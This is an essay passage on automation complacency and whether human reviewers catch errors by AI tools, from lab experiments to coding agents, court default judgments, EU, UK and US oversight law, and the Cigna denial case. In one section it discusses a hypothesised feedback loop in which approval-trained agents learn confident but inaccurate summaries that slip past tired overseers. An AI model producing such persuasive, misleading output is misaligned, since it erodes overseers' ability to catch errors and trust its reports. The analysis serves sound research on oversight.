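Moray and Inagaki, in *Attention and Complacency* (2000), objected that most experiments in this field don't show complacency. Someone who has to watch several things should look less often at those that rarely go wrong. Even if they divide their attention in the best possible way, some failures will happen while they are looking elsewhere, so a missed failure doesn't show that they looked too rarely. To show complacency, researchers would have to work out how often people ought to look and then show that they look less often than that.

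In Skitka's experiment, a gauge that entered the red zone returned to normal after ten seconds if nobody reacted, so a student who glanced at it every 20 seconds would miss half of the unannounced events. Whether 20 seconds is too long depends on how much attention the joystick needed and how the student weighed the two tasks, and the experiment didn't specify how much either task counted.

The same reasoning applies to the invented office. Suppose a thorough check takes ten minutes and catches 80% of errors. If 100 of 9,000 proposals are wrong, the office needs about 112 checks, or almost 19 hours of work, to find one error. A reviewer who skims most proposals is using the office's time well if the typical error is a £20 underpayment, but is checking far too little if it leaves a family without money for a month. The catch rate is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from it alone whether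 the reviewer is complacent.

This is a strong objection, and much of the early evidence doesn't answer it. Participants in the 1993 experiment caught only a third of the failures when the automation's reliability was constant, but nobody calculated how many they would have caught with the best strategy.

One way to separate complacency from sensible checking is to compare people's monitoring with the best possible strategy. In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson modelled that strategy for a flight simulation with one automated task, and it was the same however reliable the automation was. Applying the model to existing data, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently. This supports the idea of complacency, but these people became more efficient over time, whereas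 complacency ought to get worse as people grow used to a reliable system. Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that complacency didn't explain the poor monitoring.

If students in Skitka's experiment looked at the gauges less because they had better uses for their time, their work with the joystick should have improved. It did not improve significantly, and students with the aid said they had made as much effort as the others. These results count against that explanation, though the joystick scores varied so much that the experiment could have missed a small gain.

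Researchers can also raise the stakes or the error rate and see whether people check more. People who are using their attention sensibly should check more once they know about the change, while complacent people would not.

Parasuraman and Manzey accept that missed failures aren't enough to show that people checked too little, and they point to studies that recorded where people looked. In a simulation with experienced air traffic controllers, an aid that warned of possible collisions failed to report one. Controllers who missed the possible collision had looked at the radar display less than those who noticed it. Bahner and her colleagues set a standard for sufficient checking by working out which readings a person needed to verify each diagnosis. They then counted how many of those readings each participant had called up, which was generally fewer than needed.

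This is better evidence, but it only partly answers the objection. Calling up every reading is the right standard if the goal is to verify every diagnosis, but Moray and Inagaki argue that this may not be the best goal. The objection is weaker for commission errors, because a student about to press a button on the aid's instruction knows exactly which gauge to check and can do so at a glance.

The objection also depends on people knowing roughly how often the system fails. Pilots and plant operators often find out when they have missed something, but a reviewer in a benefits office may never hear about a silent error. In the invented office, reviewers catch 40 of the 100 wrong proposals each month. If they judge the system by the errors they catch, they will think it gets one proposal in 225 wrong, when the true figure is one in 90. A reviewer who sensibly decides how much to check from that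 estimate will check too little, catch fewer errors, and conclude the system has improved.

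## Whether caseworkers and people supervising AI agents do the same

Caseworkers usually have more time than the students and pilots in most experiments on complacency, and they may later have to explain their decisions to a claimant, a manager or a court. The extra time and the accountability should both make errors easier to catch.

How much more time they have depends on the office, though. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, attorneys spend an average of four minutes reviewing each request for a debt judgment, according to *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), by Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues. In that time they have to check more than a dozen legal requirements against about 55 pages of documents, which leaves less than 20 seconds per requirement, compared with the ten seconds that students in Skitka's flight simulation had to react to a gauge.

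### Officials who receive wrong advice

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) provides some of the most encouraging evidence, drawn from real decisions at a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers decide which reports to "screen in" for investigation, and a model shows them a risk score for each one. Because of a technical fault, the system miscalculated some of the inputs, such as a family's history with child welfare services, so workers sometimes saw a wrong score. The researchers calculated the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions.

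The workers paid attention to the scores, but they were less likely to follow a wrong one, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They also screened in some families with low scores based on their own experience and information from other sources, according to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*.

They had good conditions for doing so. The fault affected the score but not the underlying records, so workers could still look up a family's true history. They were also assessing real allegations, and De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that people might behave differently when assessing hypothetical calls in a laboratory.

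A reviewer who approves draft decisions is less likely to catch errors than the call workers were. The call workers had to decide on every report and had the score as one piece of information among several, but the reviewer starts with an answer and has less reason to open the records. The study also can't show what share of errors workers catch, because a risk score is only an estimate and a worker can have good reasons to depart from a correct one.

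Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), tested whether people are more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. In three experiments in the Netherlands, participants were not. In the second experiment, with 904 participants, people followed advice more often when it matched stereotypes about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. The researchers call this selective adherence.

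The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found no selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the result may not hold in a country without such a scandal, or in the Netherlands ten years later.

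These experiments don't show that officials check advice well. They compare how much officials trust a wrong algorithm with how much they trust a wrong expert, so they can't detect whether officials trust both too much.

### Service staff who use generative AI

Service staff increasingly use AI to write letters and reports that they then have to check. Le and Kunz (2026), in *When humans stop thinking*, asked 1,370 people in six experiments to imagine such a job and judge what the AI had written. They define AI complacency as intentionally neglecting to check AI output, which is narrower than the usual meaning because it leaves out people who don't realise they are checking too little.

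In the first experiment, participants worked for an imaginary marketing agency and reviewed four social media posts for a clothes shop. Two of the posts contradicted the client's instructions, for example by advertising that the shop was open 24 hours a day. The researchers told some participants to check everything thoroughly and justify their decisions to a manager. They told the others that a basic check was enough and that no manager would look at the posts.

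Participants who felt less accountable rated themselves as more complacent. Each extra point of self-rated complacency was associated with 60% to 75% higher odds of accepting a wrong post, but with no significant change in the odds of accepting a correct one.

The pattern was similar among 160 retail workers who checked a summary of customer reviews. Their years of retail experience made no significant difference to whether they accepted the incorrect summary, but workers who felt readier to use AI were more likely to accept it. Each extra point on the readiness scale was associated with about twice the odds of accepting it.

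Three of the experiments varied the working conditions. When participants processed a refund, low accountability was clearly linked to complacency only if the task was complicated and they also had other urgent work. This fits the laboratory finding that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once. When participants scheduled clinic appointments, complacent participants were less willing to check the AI's work if they were part of a team, but not if they worked independently. When participants handled a warranty claim, complacent participants were more inclined to trust a wrong letter if their employer judged them on following the procedure, but not if it judged them on the outcome.

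Kunz and Le's evidence doesn't establish the claim, made in their summary for managers, that lack of accountability is the "primary driver" of complacency. They assigned the instructions at random, but their main analyses use how accountable people said they felt, and people who feel accountable may be more conscientious anyway. Participants also rated their own complacency. In the three experiments that measured whether people accepted wrong output, felt accountability had no significant direct link with accepting it, only an indirect one through those self-ratings. In the refund and clinic experiments, complacency rose more with each extra point of overreliance (deference to the AI's supposed expertise) than with each point of missing accountability.

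So accountability may well matter, but an office can't use these experiments to estimate how many more errors its staff would catch if a manager asked them to justify their approvals.

### Checking a coding agent's work

Programming is a convenient setting for studying how people check an AI agent, because researchers can establish whether the agent's work is correct. For *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. Several described checking less once the AI had performed well, and one said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." This is much as the attentional model would predict.

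The researchers then gave 36 people six short programming tasks each. A coding agent wrote each program, and the participant had to decide when it was ready. Two of the six programs were correct. Two had a visible failure, which made an automatic check fail with a comment explaining the problem. The other two had a silent defect, which broke one of the requirements but did not make the check fail. The researchers had told participants that passing the check did not guarantee a correct program.

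Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there was a result (39%). They had to deal with the visible failures, because they couldn't hand over a program until it passed the check. The comparison therefore shows how much a clear alarm helps, but not how well people would notice a visible failure they were free to ignore.

The researchers also followed what participants did in each of the 71 tasks:

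| What happened with the silent defect | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The participant relied on the automatic check alone | 6 |
| The participant checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| The participant tested a relevant risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| A test exposed the defect, but the participant didn't recognise it | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
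| The participant fixed the defect | 28 |

One task was to calculate a member's balance from their charges and refunds. The agent's program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its code might not reveal it.

Participants did more than the required minimum in all but six tasks, so in most of the misses people were still checking, but they checked something that couldn't reveal the error. The equivalent in a benefits office is a reviewer who opens the file and confirms the name, the date of death and the amount, but never compares the receipt with the form.

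Participants didn't realise how much they had missed. They failed to fix the silent defect in 43 tasks, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence that the program met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. After three tasks the researchers showed them their results. The share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, but their confidence hardly changed.

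The seven participants with advanced skill in the programming language fixed 57% of their silent defects, while the six beginners fixed 17%. Experience with AI agents made no significant difference, so people who delegated a lot of work to agents hadn't necessarily learned to check it.

A visible failure may have made people more careful, but not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct program came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive.

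The 39% figure shouldn't be applied to casework. It depends heavily on the defects the researchers chose, since participants fixed 75% of them in the charges task but only 8% in another. Some participants said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher. A programmer can also test a doubtful rule by running it with invented figures, while a reviewer in a benefits office usually has only the claimant's file. Errors were also far more common than in most offices, with two-thirds of the programs faulty in some way, so participants didn't miss so many because errors were rare.

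### Experts who disagreed with an AI's ratings

Some casework involves judgement, such as deciding whether a company handled a complaint fairly. Rating a teaching video also involves judgement, though nobody's income depends on it. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 experts with teaching experience to score 12 videos on ten aspects, from factual accuracy to pacing. The experts scored each video alone, then saw an AI's scores and reasons, rated how much they agreed with each, and could change their own scores.

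The researchers altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They told the experts that the AI could be wrong, but not that they had planted errors. The researchers then excluded the planted errors that the experts couldn't fairly have verified, which left 26. The experts disagreed with these scores 44% of the time, and with 10% of the AI's scores that were about right.

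Bigger errors were easier to catch. The experts caught 29% of those off by two points and 55% of those off by four. They were also somewhat better at noticing undeserved praise (51%) than undeserved criticism (40%).

Even a false-alarm rate of 10% would matter in an office where errors are rare. If reviewers in the invented office caught 44% of its 100 wrong proposals and queried 10% of its 8,900 right ones, they would stop 44 errors and make 890 needless queries. Real reviewers would probably respond by querying less, and so miss more errors.

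The experts rarely changed their own scores. They revised 21% of them when the AI's score was a planted error and 17% when it was about right. They had already scored the video themselves, so an expert who thought the AI was wrong could reject its score by leaving their own unchanged, and the low revision rate doesn't mean that they accepted the errors. When the AI's score was a planted error, only 17% of the revisions moved towards it. A reviewer who sees the system's proposal first has no earlier answer to keep, so doing nothing means approving the proposal.

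The AI also flagged things the experts had missed. In a video on cell division, it flagged that the narrator placed DNA copying in the wrong phase. All 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one wrote that they didn't know enough biology to judge it. On the scores the researchers hadn't altered, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's assessment. Some of this improvement may have come from scoring the videos a second time, since no group did so without the AI.

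### Law students who did better with AI help

The study of debt judgments comes closest to casework. When a company sues someone over a debt and the person doesn't respond, the company can ask the court for a default judgment, which the court can grant without a trial. Only 6% of defendants in debt cases at the Los Angeles court respond, so the person reviewing the request may be the only one who checks the company's claim for mistakes.

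Without AI, the court's reviewers missed serious defects. Worledge and colleagues examined 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment. In 4% of them, a serious defect should have prevented the judgment, for instance because the company had sued too late. The researchers had drawn 92 of the 188 cases at random from the requests for a default judgment. Six of these had such a defect, but the court had rejected none of the 92 on the requirements that the researchers examined.

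The researchers built an assistant that recommends whether a case meets each requirement. It uses the language model GPT-4.1 and supports every recommendation with quotes or tables from the case file, with links to the source pages. They then trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave each student 12 real cases, with up to ten minutes per case. They randomly chose which students could use the assistant.

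Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate in judging the requirements and spent 25.9% less time on each one. The gains were largest when they had to find a particular fact in a long file. Accuracy rose from 78% to 88% for the date of the last payment and from 86% to 95% for the amount of the debt. Accuracy hardly changed (90% and 91%) when they only had to compare the company's request with its original complaint.

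At first sight this contradicts the studies of programmers and teaching experts.

| | Coding agent | Teaching videos | Default judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checked | 36 people with at least basic programming skills | 12 people with teaching experience | 66 law students, some without AI |
| What the AI provided | A finished program that often passed a basic check | A score with reasons | A recommendation with quotes and links to pages |
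| How often it was wrong | One-third silently, one-third visibly | 28% of scores altered, plus its own errors | About 7% of recommendations |
| Main result | 39% of silent defects fixed | 44% of planted errors caught | 5.3 points more accurate than without AI |

The results differ partly because the studies measured different things. The first two figures count only cases in which the AI was wrong. The third covers all cases, and the assistant was right in about 93% of them. In Skitka's experiment, too, students with a computer aid did better overall despite missing many of its errors. When the assistant was wrong, the law students who used it usually corrected it, but they were still right somewhat less often than students who had never seen its recommendation.

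The task also suited this kind of help. Finding the date of the last payment in 55 pages takes a while, but confirming it on a page the assistant has opened takes seconds. The programmers couldn't check as quickly, because nothing in a finished program shows which requirement it breaks.

A quote from the file lets a reviewer catch an invented or misread fact, but it helps less when the AI has left something out. In the burial claim with the overlooked transport receipt, an assistant could correctly quote the "no" on the form and link to the right page, and the reviewer would confirm the quote without learning about the receipt. The study also doesn't show how much the quotes contributed, because no group used the same assistant without quotes.

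The error rate also differs. With seven requirements in each of 12 cases, a student who used the assistant would have seen about six wrong recommendations in the session. That rate is lower than in the other two studies but more than six times the rate in the invented office. These students had just learned what a bad case looks like and then saw a wrong recommendation in about every other case, so they had more reason to stay alert than someone who has approved good proposals for months.

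The study provides weaker evidence about catching defects than about overall accuracy. Only 11 of the case reviews compared in each group involved a defect serious enough to prevent a judgment. Students with the assistant rejected nine of these and students without it rejected eight, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Students with the assistant also accepted more of the cases without such a defect (91% compared with 82%), so much of their gain in accuracy came from fewer needless rejections. If a student ran out of time, the website recorded the remaining requirements as met, which could have made slower students look less careful than they were.

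The students also worked from a list of requirements that lawyers had written in advance. Their results show that AI can help people check for known defects, but a case outside the design limits may have a problem that isn't on any list.

### Does overseeing agents degrade the overseer?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) makes a more pessimistic argument about what happens over time. It extends Bainbridge's ironies of automation to AI agents and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". Some steps in the argument have much better support than others.

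An agent can produce plans, explanations and tool calls faster than anyone can read them, and the user has other work to do. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. This is plausible for a person who watches an agent all day. But an office doesn't have to show a reviewer everything the agent did. The assistant for default judgments reduced the amount of reading, and the law students who used it were faster and more accurate.

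Next, people who can't check everything turn to shortcuts, such as assuming that a program is correct because it passed its tests. Some participants in the coding study did exactly this. But most did some further checking, and they caught more defects in the second round than in the first. Over a single session, at least, overseeing an agent and getting feedback seems to have made them better at it. (The tasks varied in difficulty, but the improvement remained when the researchers allowed for this.)

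Mitchell and colleagues also argue that people who let AI do the work get less practice, so over time they may lose the knowledge they need to judge that work. They cite users who report this loss and a study that measured lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Self-reports can be wrong, and a difference in brain activity during a task doesn't prove a lasting loss of ability. None of the studies of programmers, teaching experts and law students lasted long enough to test the claim, though research on clinicians is more directly relevant.

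This step also combines delegating work with overseeing it, which can affect skill differently. Someone who lets an agent write an essay isn't practising writing, but someone who oversees an agent by reading the evidence and reaching a conclusion is practising at least part of the original job, as the call workers in Allegheny County did. If skill fades, lack of practice is the more likely cause, and reviewers can get plenty of practice or hardly any.

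The claim that less skilled people make worse overseers has better support. The advanced programmers fixed more than three times the share of silent defects that the beginners did, and the teaching experts overlooked a mistake in biology that a biologist would probably have noticed. But these differences between people don't show that a person gets worse after a year of supervising an agent.

The last step is a feedback loop. If developers use people's approvals to train an agent, and tired people approve whatever is easy to read, training may favour confident summaries over accurate ones. The agent's errors would then become harder to notice, and people would approve more of them. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possibility and don't cite a case where it has happened.

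The study of teaching videos suggests that such a training signal could be poor. The experts often disagreed with planted errors, but they changed their own scores almost as rarely as when the AI was right. A developer who recorded only the changes would learn very little about which outputs were wrong. But the loop occurs only if approvals are used for training. An office can prevent the loop by training only on cases that somebody has examined independently, and a workflow of fixed rules doesn't learn from approvals.

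Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines; they reply that agents take actions instead of just returning results. The second is that better tools will solve the problem; they reply that users may not engage with better explanations. The third is that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary; they reply that nobody has shown that it will.

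A harder objection is that they compare today's overseer with a more skilled and attentive one, when an office has to compare the results of its possible arrangements. The Los Angeles court had no AI assistant, and it still let through all six seriously defective requests in the sample. If a reviewer's skills decline a little but the combined system makes far fewer errors, claimants are better off. On this view, the number and severity of the remaining errors matter more than whether oversight degrades the overseer.

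The available evidence can't settle this, because the law students used the assistant for only one session and the argument is about effects over months and years. Worledge and colleagues warn that people may come to rely on it too much over time, and they are planning a year-long study with the court. Even in that study, average accuracy could improve while accuracy fell on unusual cases, where the AI is most likely to be wrong and the reviewer's own knowledge matters most. To detect this, the court would have to measure accuracy on unusual cases separately and include some that neither the assistant nor its checklist was built for.

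## What the law requires of the person in the loop

Nobody has measured how well people oversee AI over several years, but many laws already depend on human oversight. In Europe, a decision can be unlawful because no person took part in it. In some US states, a health insurer can't refuse to pay for care as medically unnecessary unless a clinician made that decision. The laws differ a lot in what they expect of the person involved.

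### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it and includes safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

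The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided by the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU). A lender had refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information about her from the German credit agency SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for her data. It told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the details secret and said its clients made the actual decisions.

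A German court had found that a low score leads banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The CJEU ruled that if a lender "draws strongly" on a score, calculating the score is itself an automated decision. Otherwise neither SCHUFA, which calculated the score, nor the lender would have to explain the refusal properly, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the lender would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The CJEU also treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it.

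A company that sells scores therefore can't escape Article 22 just because somebody else makes the final decision. But the court didn't specify how much reliance counts as "strong", and how often people agree with a system is a poor measure of their reliance on it. In the invented office from the first section, reviewers approve 97.6% of the system's proposals and miss most of the errors. Perfect reviewers would approve 98.9%, the share of proposals that are right.

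Breaking Article 22 can lead to a large fine. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's software had automatically deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and they lost income as a result. The fine also covers Uber's failure to tell drivers enough about this. Uber has appealed. Biçer (2026) reports in *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions* that Uber calls the fine disproportionate and says people now take part in these decisions.

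### The EU AI Act

In the Uber case, the regulator found that no person took part. The EU AI Act also covers systems that work alongside a person, if it classes them as high-risk. These include AI that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits and AI that lenders use to assess creditworthiness. For life and health insurance, the high-risk list covers risk assessment and pricing, but not claims handling.

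Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. The design must also enable the overseer to stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

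The law is unusual in naming a psychological effect, but knowing about it protects people only modestly. Skitka's lesson on the errors the effect causes reduced students' commission errors but not their omission errors.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

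### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened it. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with new rules, fully in force since 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Such a decision is usually legal, as long as the organisation tells the person about it and lets them respond, ask for human intervention and contest the result. The main remaining restriction is on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information, so it could affect decisions about disability benefits more than those about, say, parking permits.

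The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using software to evaluate things like a person's reliability or finances. Ministers can also specify by regulation what counts. The same Act has a weaker test for the intelligence services. Under that test, a decision isn't entirely automated if the process gives a person an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it, and on that wording the person need not use the opportunity.

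The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, addresses this in its March 2026 draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The person should review every decision while it can still change, have the authority to change it, understand the system's logic and limitations, and take the relevant data into account. Spot checks aren't enough, because the decisions that nobody checks have no human involvement. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as human involvement either. The organisation should also keep a record of what the person did.

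If a system settles some claims alone and passes the rest to staff, its decisions on the claims it settles are solely automated, however carefully staff decide the others. This includes approvals, since the draft lists both approving and refusing a benefit as decisions with legal effect.

HMRC's child benefit rollout ended before the ICO's draft appeared, but it would have been hard to judge under that draft. According to HMRC, staff made the decision to suspend payments, but its temporary staff probably didn't have the training or the information that the ICO now describes.

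The draft also excludes some automation. If a business decides which payment cards to accept and software applies that rule, the ICO considers that a person made the decision in advance. The ICO doesn't specify how complicated a rule can be before this no longer applies. The AI Act likewise isn't meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people. That leaves a gap, because fixed rules caused some of the worst errors described earlier, including the unlawful cancellations in Australia.

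The ICO (2026) consulted on the draft until 29 May and indicated that final guidance would follow in the summer. A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, is not expected to take effect until 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for UK public bodies, warns that decisions outside the rules on solely automated processing may still need human review under other laws.

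### US rules on refusing medical claims

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. The PACT Act, a federal law on veterans' benefits, includes a principle against end-to-end automation, and some states have passed rules for health insurers.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may decide what is medically necessary. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. The law covers any "algorithm, or other software tool" as well as AI, so an insurer can't avoid it by using simple software.

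Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in mid-2026, requires an insurer's medical director to individually review each denial based on medical necessity. The director must exercise independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

Both laws focus on refusals, so insurers can still approve claims automatically. This approach makes sense when a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money. It would work less well for a benefits office, where a wrong approval can leave a family in debt. More states may follow. NFP's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed* reports that several legislatures are considering rules on AI in coverage decisions.

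The table compares what the texts require of the person who decides or reviews.

| Text | Authority to change the result | Competence | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Can disregard or reverse the output | Competence and training | Must be able to understand the system and its output | Not specified, though overseers must get "necessary support" |
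| *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* | Only "meaningful" involvement | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| ICO draft guidance | Discretion and authority to alter the decision | Trained and qualified | Must take the relevant data into account | Before the decision applies, with no minimum |
| California, SB 1120 | Makes the decision | Licensed and competent in the clinical issues | Provider's recommendation, clinical history and circumstances | No minimum |
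| Arizona, HB 2175 | Reviews each denial, using independent judgment | Medical director | May not rely solely on a recommendation | No minimum |

None of them sets a minimum time for a review. A fixed minimum would be crude, because some files take seconds to check and others an hour. But without enough time, the other conditions may have no effect in practice.

### Bulk denials at Cigna

This problem is central to a dispute over PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis"), software used by the US health insurer Cigna. PxDx checks whether Cigna covers the test or procedure for the diagnosis on the claim. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors signed off the resulting denials in batches without opening patients' files. Over two months in 2022, they reportedly denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

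Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. According to Hilton's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, they allege that Cigna used the PxDx software to reject hundreds of thousands of claims without the individual examination that California law required. Cigna disputes the allegations. It has described PxDx as simple sorting software that doesn't use AI and speeds up payment for routine, low-cost procedures. It also says the review happens after treatment, so it doesn't stop anyone from getting care.

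Judge Dale Drozd rejected some of the plaintiffs' claims but allowed them to file a fourth amended complaint, Hilton reports. The allegations remain unproven, and in August 2026 the two sides were still gathering evidence. According to a joint filing in *Kisting-Leung et al v. Cigna Corp* (2026), Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and its witnesses would testify only once for this case and a similar one in Connecticut.

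If the allegations are true, Cigna's reviewers had the right qualifications and, at least formally, the power to decide, but lacked information and time. Reviewing 300,000 claims at 1.2 seconds each takes 100 hours. At four minutes each, the average for debt judgments at the Los Angeles court, it would take 20,000 hours, which is about two months of full-time work for 67 doctors.

These denials would have satisfied a law that required only a doctor's signature. They would not have satisfied SB 1120, which requires the reviewer to consider the patient's clinical history and so to look at it, but that law wasn't in force in 2022. Cigna's point about simple software would also matter little under SB 1120, which covers any software tool and reviews that take place after treatment.

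If payment depends only on whether two codes match, the doctor's signature adds nothing, though in that case Cigna could argue that opening the file wouldn't change the result. If a patient had a good medical reason for the test that isn't on Cigna's list, the software wouldn't detect it and neither would a doctor who hadn't opened the file.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Would stricter conditions fix this? Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, doubts it. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise that staff can use their own judgment, and seven require human involvement to be meaningful. His argument has roughly four premises:

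1. These policies allow governments to use risky algorithms on the condition that a person oversees them.
2. People can't reliably do the overseeing that the policies expect.
3. The promise of oversight still reassures lawmakers and the public, so they accept algorithms they ought to reject or fix.
4. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the staff using the algorithm, and not on the leaders and vendors who chose and built it.

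He concludes that oversight rules make flawed systems look legitimate without making them safe.

Most of his evidence concerns whether people can do the job. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a token reviewer. Giving reviewers real discretion doesn't necessarily help, because they often use it badly. In several US jurisdictions, judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, which led to more detention. Police in London thought matches from a facial recognition system were right three times as often as they were. Some studies also found that explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. This is a problem for rules based on the assumption that people oversee a system better when they understand it better.

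Green uses *State v. Loomis* to show how oversight reassures people. In that case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again. The court was worried about errors and bias in such tools, but accepted COMPAS because judges kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence on the grounds that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a tool can't improve sentences unless it changes some of them, so there is no reason to use one that isn't allowed to change any.

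In his example of misplaced blame, Detroit police arrested a Black man after a wrong facial recognition match. The vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators, but the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

### Replies to Green

The second premise is true if "reliably" means catching nearly every error, but an unreliable check can still be worth having, as it is in the invented office. Green acknowledges that call workers in Allegheny County overrode many wrong risk scores. More recently, law students corrected most of an AI assistant's wrong recommendations on debt judgments. The studies Green cites differ a lot in the task and in what people could check, so they don't show that every form of review will fail.

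The claim about reassurance is plausible but harder to test. It assumes that without a promise of oversight, governments would reject more bad algorithms. Some might, but others may automate with fewer protections if no rule requires oversight. India's provident fund advertises that no human is involved in its automatic claims, and the UK has relaxed its restrictions on solely automated decisions.

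Green also argues that if an algorithm needs many overrides, or ignores something important, the agency should fix it or stop using it. This is good advice for known flaws, like a missing rule for burial transport. It doesn't help with unexpected exceptions, because nobody knows what to fix until one turns up, so an office needs somebody who can recognise them even if the software is otherwise excellent.

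Green would keep human oversight, but he proposes that an agency should have to justify in writing any use of an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, with evidence that the planned oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The agency would have to publish this justification and get approval through a public review before using the algorithm.

This is probably the best reply to his own critique. It would make the agency's leaders responsible for showing that a reviewer can do the job, whereas none of the texts in the table sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. The agency could produce some of the evidence by placing known errors among real cases.

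The evidence applies only to the process the agency tested. HMRC ran its child benefit pilot with experienced staff, an early PAYE check and 12 months of travel data, then changed all three for the rollout. The pilot might have earned HMRC approval under Green's proposal, but that approval would have protected families only if HMRC had to apply again when it made those changes.

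## Designing a review that can catch errors

Green proposes requiring agencies to prove that their oversight works. An agency that tried might find that its reviewers never had a realistic chance of catching errors. Reviewers can only catch errors in the cases they receive, and they need useful evidence, enough time and the ability to decide a case without the system.

### Which cases to review

Some laws give an office a reason to review every case, because a decision that nobody reviews counts as solely automated. But reviewing every case can leave too little time to review any of them properly. Suppose the invented office has only 150 hours a month to check its 9,000 proposals, 100 of which are wrong. Its reviewers can glance at each proposal for a minute, or check 900 of them for ten minutes each.

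If the office picks the 900 proposals at random, about ten will be wrong. Reviewers who catch 80% of errors will stop eight of them, which takes almost 19 hours of review per error stopped. If the office instead uses a model that finds wrong proposals at three times the rate of random selection, about 30 of the 900 will be wrong. Reviewers will then stop 24, at about six hours each, but the other 8,100 proposals will still go out unread, and about 70 of those will be wrong.

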